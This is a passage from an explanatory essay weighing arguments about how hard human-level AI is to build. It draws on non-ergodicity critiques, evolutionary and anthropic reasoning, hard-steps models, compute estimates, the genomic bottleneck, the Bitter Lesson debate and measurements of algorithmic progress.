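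Landgrebe and Smith borrowed a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. Each gambler starts with $100, and their money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so a large crowd of gamblers gains 5% per round on average. But a gambler who has one good round and one bad round ends up with $90. The typical growth factor is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a gambler with fifty good rounds and fifty bad ones has 52 cents. The average is over $13,000 because a few extremely lucky gamblers hold nearly all the money.

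A machine learning program's results on its training data reliably predict its later performance only if later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that earlier ones did not represent. They conclude that good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance on future data.

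However, the gamble is a poor example of something that nobody can model, because one sentence describes it completely and a program could work out the rule from a few hundred rounds. The gambler's wealth has no stable long-run average that matches the crowd's, but the multipliers follow a stable pattern. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not carry over to real complex systems because, they say, those lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on that absence of patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Human life contains plenty of patterns. For example, people get hungry around midday, answer when someone greets them, and mostly stop at red lights. The lack of a guarantee of success also does not make success impossible.

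### Does a builder need a model of a person?

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system and, according to a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If so, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. They make a similar point about theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. These theorems prove that suitable settings exist but not that training will find them.

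These replies are reasonable, but they narrow the claim. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once somebody knows them. On this view, a program with human abilities could exist, but nobody can obtain it. They also write that they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, either directly or through training methods that people develop. This is a claim about relative difficulty, because it concerns what human researchers can do.

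Nobody could measure 10^26 particles, but this matters only if building general intelligence requires copying a brain. The book claims that software emulation of the human neurocognitive system is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review by a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, considered this one of the book's weakest points. He distinguished emulation, which reproduces a system's inner workings, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. A pocket calculator gets the same totals as an accountant without containing anything like an accountant's brain. He argued that most AI researchers want simulation, so a proof that emulation is impossible would not affect their project. He compared the book's argument to saying that only a ladder could reach the moon and that no ladder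 is long enough.

Rapaport also objected to the precision that Landgrebe and Smith demanded in the book. They wanted an explanation of which cells and molecules generate a particular memory, and self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and people get by with models that leave out most of the world. Rapaport suggested that this is necessary, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would be unable to act.

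Rapaport's most basic objection was that "cannot" can mean either that something is logically impossible or that nobody currently knows how to do it. Turing proved an impossibility of the first kind when he showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No future discovery will change that. Landgrebe and Smith claimed the same kind of impossibility, but according to Rapaport their evidence shows only that people do not currently know how to model complex systems. They argued that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and cited physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought it could not be done. Rapaport replied that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

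He also noticed that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable prediction. Under that definition, such models are necessarily unavailable, and the open question is whether human intelligence is a complex system in that sense. A textbook that the book cites takes the opposite view and describes complex systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport rejected the impossibility argument, but he thought that ChatGPT did not understand what it wrote, and that statistical learning would probably need help from other methods, such as explicit reasoning about common sense. One can therefore reject the argument without believing that any particular approach will succeed.

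### Would the argument rule out human learning?

A woman who grows up in a fishing village and moves to a large city at twenty has learned from one distribution and has to act in another. People make moves like this all the time, and most learn to use the underground within a week. If learning from the past could never prepare anyone for such a change, they would be as helpless as the machine.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If so, an unpredictable world is no barrier to intelligence as such, and their argument depends on some difference between brains and computers. They are materialists, so they can't appeal to a soul. They say that even an exact simulation of a brain would only reproduce one course of events and would still face the problem of forecasting an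 open world. This is true, but the brain faces the same problem and manages fairly well, so a simulation with the same senses and body should manage equally well.

The remaining claim is that nobody can obtain the program. Here, too, a working system is different from a model of it. Shepherds had no model of a dog's brain, but they bred dogs that can gather a scattered flock and respond to a distant whistle. This shows that people can produce a capable system by keeping what works, even if they don't understand it. Dogs are not computer programs, though, so the same approach may not work with machines.

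Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a trained neural network is an implicit model, and that training will never make it good enough. This may be right for any given method, but it is a prediction about what training can achieve. The way to test it is to train systems and see what they can do in unfamiliar situations. Landgrebe and Smith criticise the benchmarks developers use for this, but concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis.

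### The worst case and the case that matters

A host is deciding which of fifty friends to invite, subject to conditions such as "invite Ann or Ben" and "leave out Ben or Carla". There are about a quadrillion possible guest lists. But if each condition involves only two people, a computer can find a suitable list quickly, because one choice forces others. Leaving out Ann means inviting Ben, which means leaving out Carla. If conditions can involve three people, a choice may force nothing, and no known method is fast for every set of conditions. Even then, many sets are easy. With only four conditions, for example, the host could find a suitable list by hand.

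Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, and Guerzhoy used it to explain what went wrong with the Ingenia theorem. The general problem is intractable if P ≠ NP, but this doesn't make any particular instance hard. Showing that one host's problem is hard requires looking at that host's conditions. In the same way, a theorem about every distribution that a fast program can generate doesn't establish how hard it is to learn from the one distribution that people produce. Guerzhoy added that nobody has shown this distribution to be easy either.

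Intractability also describes how fast the number of steps grows as a problem gets larger. A method that takes 2^n steps counts as intractable and one that takes n^10 steps counts as tractable, but when n is 20, the first takes about a million steps and the second about ten trillion. Van Rooij and colleagues accepted that Ingenia might succeed in very simple situations but maintained that the situations people face are far too complex. They would be right if the data had no usable structure, since a thousand binary digits can describe 2^1000 different situations. If the data has structure, most of those situations never occur, and a learner can treat many of the rest alike. The difficulty of the human case therefore depends on how much structure it has and how easily a learner can find it, which the theorem doesn't measure.

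A later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), sorts arguments against language models by the kind of computational limit they invoke. Guerzhoy found that many of them essentially claim that a system cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. He argues that it is difficult to believe that no physical process could tractably produce a language user, because physical processes on Earth did produce language users. If the problem is intractable and P ≠ NP, then something exponentially unlikely must have happened, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP.

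Guerzhoy's own criticism of the Ingenia theorem suggests a less drastic answer. Even if P ≠ NP and the general problem is intractable, evolution may have faced one of the easier versions. Its success would then be evidence about the version that matters, which no worst-case theorem can provide. Guerzhoy also mentions the alternative that evolution's success was exponentially unlikely, and that observers exist only where it happened.

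## What evolution and the brain show

Natural selection, a physical process, has produced general intelligence at least once. It works without foresight or a theory of the mind, yet it turned small wormlike animals into people in a little more than half a billion years. Several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should be able to do something similar.

### The evolutionary argument

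The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence mechanically, without miracles, then people can probably produce it too before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke this reasoning into smaller steps:

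1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

They accepted the first step and were willing to grant the fourth. The third step compares two very different kinds of search. Evolution tries small random changes in huge populations over many generations, while engineers get far fewer attempts but can use theory and planning. Shulman noted in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern people. But evolution also produced the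 housefly, and no engineer can build a machine that does what a housefly does, which includes finding its own fuel, dodging swats and producing hundreds of offspring.

So the third step needs support from outside the argument, such as evidence about how good engineers are at this kind of problem. Shulman and Bostrom added that someone with enough faith in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, since engineers might solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

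### Why success on Earth may prove little

The second step looks harmless, but most of the trouble is there. Shulman and Bostrom asked readers to compare two scenarios:

- **Non-hard Intelligence.** There are many simple, easily discovered designs for intelligence, and a smooth series of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains. Most planets with life eventually produce intelligent inhabitants.
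- **Hard Intelligence.** Workable designs are rare, and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one planet with life in 10^1000 has it.

The second scenario would need an inconceivably large universe for anyone to exist, but in some cosmological theories the universe is infinite. In both scenarios, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that evolution succeeded, because the planets where it failed have nobody to investigate. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only those in a position to observe can collect the evidence.

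Bats and dolphins have evolved sonar, which is good evidence that sonar isn't absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, people would probably have found themselves on a planet without it. The same inference fails for intelligence, because people could not have found themselves on a planet without it.

### Two ways to reason about being here

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, as is easiest to see in a thought experiment that Shulman and Bostrom called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in rooms 1 to 1000. You know how the experiment works, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

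One answer uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is a set of observers that one has to choose, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was only 1 in 100. The probability of heads is therefore

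(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

The other answer adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you know your room number, you should consider tails a hundred times as likely. Learning the number then exactly cancels this advantage for tails.

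| | Probability of heads before you learn your room number | Probability of heads after you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The two assumptions lead to conclusions that are just as different about evolution. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, then in both scenarios all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, so under SSA the fact that people exist doesn't favour either scenario. Under SIA, it favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because that scenario has so many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

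Almost nothing a biologist might discover could change that verdict, which is a reason to distrust it. Another awkward consequence of SIA is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. Some philosophers accept these consequences, and for them the second step of the evolutionary argument holds. But SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if it typically arose early, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth.

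A related objection comes from the debate about the origin of life. The physicist Brandon Carter, who pioneered this way of reasoning, held that we can learn nothing from life on Earth about how easily life starts, because anyone asking the question already knows it started here. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's reply that we should judge such evidence as it would have looked beforehand. For example, a woman might wake up after an operation without knowing whether it was routine or one that kills nearly everybody. She could never have observed her own death, but her survival still seems excellent evidence that the operation was routine.

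It is less clear whether this applies to evolution. The patient existed before the operation and could have worked out her chances then, but nobody was around beforehand to work out the chances that evolution on Earth would produce people. Because the dispute is unsettled, it makes sense to look for evidence that would count even under SSA.

### Clever animals outside the human line

Anyone able to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve must have ancestors in which it evolved, but this observation selection effect doesn't guarantee that anything similar evolved elsewhere in the family tree. Convergent evolution, the independent evolution of the same trait in separate lineages, is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

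The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and also the ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses still evolved large central nervous systems, and they have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. The human line split from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

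So evolution got from a worm to complex learning and tool use several times. Before learning about these animals, one might have thought that this stretch contained some nearly impossible step, and the animals make that much less likely. Shulman saw three possibilities that remain:

- Human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily from such beginnings.
- There is a hard step between the abilities of crows, octopuses or chimpanzees and those of people.
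- The lucky event came earlier, and the worm's nervous system happened to be one that later evolution could easily extend.

The last possibility is hard to exclude, because every animal in the comparison inherited that nervous system. Eyes provide a precedent. Animals have evolved eyes many times, with very different anatomies, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Something equally inconspicuous in the worm could have made large brains possible. Computer models have predicted the behaviour of single neurons well, which suggests that neurons have no extraordinary hidden property, but the models could still be missing something important.

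It is also possible that crows and octopuses solve problems by methods that don't extend to science or law, just as nobody can turn a chess program into a general intelligence by making it bigger. If so, we could learn little about human-level brains from the fact that brains like theirs evolve easily.

People may be the reason no other animal has reached human-level intelligence, since they have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find themselves alone even if intelligence evolves easily.

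### The timing of human evolution

In 1983, Carter proposed using the time evolution took as another source of evidence. He compared three times: how long intelligent life would be expected to take to evolve on a planet like Earth, which nobody knows; how long it actually took; and how long the planet stays habitable. For the time available, he used the Sun's lifespan of about ten billion years, roughly half of which had passed when people appeared.

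The expected time for intelligence to evolve depends on biology, and the time available depends on the physics of stars, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates this with radioactive half-lives. Of about 3,000 known half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of the time Earth takes to orbit the Sun. By the same reasoning, the expected time is probably either much shorter or much longer than a star's lifespan.

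If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable, people should have appeared when Earth was young, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay. If it usually took much longer, it would never appear on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear fairly late. Since people did appear late, Carter concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any particular planet. This supports the researchers who think intelligence is hard, at least if "hard" means that evolution needed a lot of search to find it.

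Carter attributed the difficulty to a few essential evolutionary transitions, now called hard steps, whose expected waiting times exceed the period in which a planet is habitable. He proposed only one or two, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the evolution of the brain as candidates. He later reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

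### Picking locks against the clock

The economist Robin Hanson used an example about locks to explain what hard steps would look like in the record. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you only hear about the attempts that succeed. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours.

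The two easy locks are recognisable from their times, but the other three took about 15 to 20 minutes each, although one is a hundred times as hard as another. An attempt can succeed within the hour only if every hard lock happens to open quickly. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about as long as the other hard locks in a successful attempt.

The time left over at the end is also about as long as the typical gap between hard steps, so we can use it to estimate how many there were. The chance of completing one very hard step by a given time is roughly proportional to that time. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance is proportional to the time raised to the power n. So if T is the whole habitable period, the share of successful planets that had succeeded by an earlier time t is (t/T)^n.

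People appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, if it has roughly 1.1 billion years left. The table shows how many of the planets that produce intelligent life would have done so at least that early.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

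Hanson's own calculation for seven steps also gave 21%, according to Shulman and Bostrom. The limit is stricter if Earth has longer left. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) cites an estimate by Graham and colleagues of up to 1.86 billion years. That would reduce the figure for seven steps to about 9%.

The evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that intelligence required a hundred separate unlikely steps. It limits the number of hard steps, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how hard each one was. A single step with a chance of 1 in 10^1000 would produce the same evidence as one with an expected wait of twenty billion years, so Hard Intelligence could still be true if evolution needed only a few extremely unlikely steps.

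The method also can't detect evolutionary traps. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop into a human-level brain, and that the first form to appear prevents others from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare because most planets get stuck. On the planets that avoided the trap, evolution would run at its normal speed, so its timing wouldn't show that they had been lucky.

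### Perhaps there were no hard steps

Carter's argument depends on his having found no reason for a long delay, but Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can suggest several. They proposed that there may have been no hard steps, and that evolution was delayed mostly because Earth was not yet suitable.

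Oxygen is the main example. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere contained almost none. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88%. Oxygen seems to have reached and stayed at such levels only about 400 million years ago, so people could not have lived here during the first 91% of Earth's history. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, so earlier life slowly made the planet fit for later life.

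Mills and colleagues also questioned the usual evidence for hard steps, which is that certain transitions happened only once. They considered the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. A transition might seem unique because it was improbable, or because the first lineage to make it took all the available space or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could repeat it. It might also have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out.

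A small amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily the last of these could go unnoticed. About 100 million years ago, it independently acquired photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts of itself. Biologists had long believed that complex cells did this only once, over a billion years ago, in the event that eventually led to land plants, which number more than 500,000 species. Only three such species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would ever have learned of them.

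This account changes the timing argument a great deal. If human-like life became possible only 400 million years ago and will stay possible for another 1 to 1.9 billion years, then people arrived between 17% and 29% of the way through the period when they could have existed, which is not suspiciously late. Most of the four-billion-year wait may then have been for breathable air, which would not be evidence about how hard brains are to design.

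Mills and colleagues said they had offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on old Earth-like planets. They also acknowledged that the rise of oxygen could have been luck. In that case there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological and would not matter for building computers.

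The hard steps model still has defenders. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* accepts that slow environmental change is a possible explanation, but argues that hard steps also explain most simply why nobody has seen any sign of intelligent aliens. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the facts reasonably well, and that it also works with fewer steps if delays accounted for some of the time. The two accounts can therefore be combined, with a few hard steps and long delays.

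### From chimpanzee to human

Whether any hard steps in evolution would also make general intelligence hard to build depends on when they came. An engineer with a computer doesn't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. A hard step in the last few million years, when apes became people, would be stronger evidence that general intelligence is hard to build.

There was little time for such steps after the human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one completed the human mind. In the simple model, the other six would be scattered at random over the preceding four billion years or so, and the chance that any of them fell in the last six million is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the split.

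One hard step is still possible, and the usual candidate is language. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argued that symbolic language and the genetic code are the two transitions that are hard for a structural reason. In both, a code and the ability to interpret it are useless without each other, so they have to develop together before the arrangement is stable. A word doesn't help a speaker, for example, if nobody understands it. Using a mathematical model of signalling games, they suggested that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition, and that small disturbances push a population off those paths. They presented this as a conjecture and did not measure how long either transition should take.

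Biologists don't agree that people are so unusual. Mills and colleagues cited a comparative study by Roth and Dicke that found precursors in other animals for every higher cognitive ability in humans. They also suggested that several human-like species may have evolved and that ours eliminated the others, possibly including the Neanderthals.

Even if language was a hard step in evolution, that difficulty might not apply to machines. Prokopenko and colleagues considered it hard for a population to establish a shared code from nothing. People have already done that, and a machine can learn from an enormous supply of existing speech and writing. Engineers still have to build something that can learn a language, but they don't need a group of machines to invent one.

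### The cost of repeating evolution

One way to build general intelligence would be to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to do this by simulating the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived.

Shulman and Bostrom started with insects. There are about 10^19 in the world, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total is 10^24. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result, since before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them. The simulation has to cover a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and Shulman and Bostrom wanted it to finish in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than real life.

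The rest depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Computing speed is measured in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. The table gives the products of their figures, and also gives the speed needed to simulate one human brain of 10^11 neurons in real time.

| Type of neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year repeat of evolution | FLOPS for one human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
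| Simplified models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 10^11 to 10^12 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 10^14 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 10^17 |
| Neurons with many separate compartments | 1 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 10^20 to 10^21 |

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end should apparently be 10^34, a thousand times the published figure. The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10^31 would take about 100 years and reaching 10^34 about 120. A year at 10^34 FLOPS comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, far more than the training compute of any existing model.

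An engineer could presumably do better than simply repeating evolution. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. In dangerous environments it may even select against large brains, because an animal that dies young gets little benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody had a good way to tell which.

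Other considerations increase the computation needed. The estimate leaves out bodies and surroundings, and a simulated animal needs something to see, eat and run away from. And if Hard Intelligence is true, repeating the history of one planet would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, so the search would have to simulate an immense number of planets. The estimate is an upper limit on the computation the search needs only if evolution on Earth wasn't very lucky.

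With very simple neurons, simulating the evolution of the human line since its split from chimpanzees would take less than about 6 × 10^27 FLOPS for a one-year run, over a billion times less than simulating all of evolution. But that calculation assumes the simulation can start from a working ape brain, which nobody knows how to program.

The computing power needed to run a brain, as opposed to evolving one, depends on how much detail the simulation must include. If very simple neurons are good enough, the supercomputer of 2012 was a hundred times faster than a human brain and could have simulated twenty years of brain activity in about ten weeks. The main obstacle would then have been not knowing what program to run. If every neuron must be modeled as many compartments, the same machine was at least ten thousand times too slow. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on about three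 pounds of tissue, but not how much of what happens in that tissue a computer would have to copy.

### A program of under a gigabyte

The genome is more informative about description length. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits and the whole sequence fits into less than 800 megabytes. That includes the instructions for the liver, skeleton and immune system as well as the brain.

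The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to contain much shorter rules for growing them. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 10^11 neurons each one leads to. The full list would take more than 400 terabytes, over half a million times the size of the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in a 2019 paper, *A Critique of Pure Learning*.

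This suggests that the design for a generally intelligent learner can be fairly short. A program of 800 megabytes is large, but people have written larger ones. But Zador did not conclude that intelligence is simple. He thought animals owe much of their ability to what evolution built into those rules, and less to learning than AI researchers tend to assume. A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, and a person who had to learn everything from scratch would need far longer than a childhood.

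The rules could also be short and still very hard to find, like the combination of a lock. The number of possible sequences as long as the human genome has almost two billion digits. The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and argued that evolution could not have searched so many sequences by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom objected that he had ignored other planets, though even 10^1000 of them would barely help with a search this large. Evolution must have relied on paths of small improvements. How much luck it took to find them depends on how many different genomes would have worked, which nobody knows.

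The genome is also not a complete program, because it needs a living cell to read it, and every human being starts with one supplied by the mother. Its instructions work only through the cell's chemistry. To run them on a computer, one would have to simulate that chemistry, which would take an impractical amount of computation, or replace it with shortcuts, which could make the program longer. The 800 megabytes are therefore a reasonable indication of how much information the design contains, but not a strict limit on the length of ordinary computer code.

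Critics also point out that a newborn can't do much. Development, experience and culture supply much of what an adult knows. Even if each of the million or so nerve fibres from an eye carried only one bit per second, two eyes would deliver about 100 terabytes over twenty years of sixteen-hour days, more than 100,000 times the information in the genome. Much of that would be repetitive, since a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next, but it is still a lot of data.

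Culture matters at least as much. A child born 30,000 years ago had nearly the same genome as a child born today, but could not have learned long division, because nobody had invented it. Much of what a single brain now seems to achieve alone took many people thousands of years to develop.

These replies are correct, but they mostly concern data. They do not show that the learner itself needs a long description, because the genome describes a person before any of that learning has happened. To copy the human arrangement, an engineer would need to find a good learner and give it a great deal to learn from. The second step takes a lot of resources, but much of the material already exists in libraries.

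## What building AI systems has required

AI companies have done much the same with libraries and the internet. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a neural network with random settings. It learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and operate a computer.

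These models are far more general than the systems Chollet described in 2019. Their development is therefore the best available evidence on how much computation general intelligence takes and how many new ideas people need to build it. If researchers have overestimated the problem's difficulty out of self-regard, they should turn out to have needed fewer ideas than they thought.

### The Bitter Lesson

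Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is the closest thing in engineering to the self-regard argument. He argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation, namely search and learning, had far outperformed methods built on researchers' own knowledge.

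In computer chess, most researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search instead. According to Sutton, the defeated researchers "were not good losers" and complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor the way people played chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

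In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Later, neural networks that learned what to look for did much better.

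Sutton thought building knowledge into AI systems always helps in the short term and is "personally satisfying to the researcher", but that progress then levels off. Researchers kept trying to make machines work the way they believed their own minds worked. This resembles the self-regard argument, though Sutton was criticising their choice of method, not their estimate of difficulty. The two are connected because anyone who thinks a machine needs everything an expert knows will expect the job to be enormous.

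He also gave a reason unrelated to vanity, which is that researchers planned as if the available computation were fixed. That is nearly true over a single project. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year grant but about a thousandfold over a twenty-year career. Someone who needed results before the grant ran out was right to put in knowledge by hand.

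Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concluded that programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them. The genome suggests a similar arrangement, since it is a fairly short description of a learner that becomes very complicated. But Sutton chose four fields in which general methods had worked best. He did not count the general methods that got plenty of computation and still failed, so his examples cannot establish how reliably such methods succeed when given plenty of it.

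### Where the human ingenuity went

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. The networks that succeeded at labelling photographs were convolutional, which means that their designers had built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would have taken many times as much computation. People also designed the rest of the network, chose the training procedure and labelled the pictures.

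When designers left something out, the system's mistakes revealed it. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that no person would do that, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Roitblat (2025) made a similar complaint about language models in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He listed seventeen things that people contribute, including the training data, the number of layers, the training task and the prompt. He listed one thing that the machine contributes, which is adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how the network responds.

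The list is fair, but its length is a poor measure of how much insight the work took. An engineer can choose the number of layers by trying several. Evolution determined how many neurons a newborn baby has and what it finds rewarding, so a learner can be generally intelligent without having designed itself. Roitblat's stronger point is that people usually pose the problem for an AI system and decide what counts as a solution, whereas an ordinary adult does both without help.

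Brooks also doubted that the approach could continue, because training already cost more than a university department could afford and chips were improving more slowly. Companies have so far continued it by spending more. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Sutton and Brooks both accepted that those networks used convolution, but they disagreed about how much such ideas matter overall. Researchers have since tried to measure this.

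### What an idea is worth in computation

If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the computation, it counts as a tenfold improvement. Measuring progress this way, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). It put the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of about 22,000.

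In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual improvements contributed to progress in AI. They trained small language models, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much extra computation the model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so that multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an older type of network, but the combined advantage was only 7.9-fold.

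Most of the missing gain seems to come from one idea, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The older network design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, in which early details tend to fade. A transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly and learns which of them matter for predicting the next one.

The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation used in training. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it was worth a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. The second idea was a better way to divide a training budget between a larger network and more text. Earlier advice had put too much of the budget into size, and correcting this was worth another factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. At the 2023 scale, the product is about 3,360,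 and if every factor of ten counts equally, the two main ideas account for 88% of it.

These figures are uncertain. The experiments with LSTMs used less than about 10^17 operations, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate roughly 100,000 times beyond the data. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. And the factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained.

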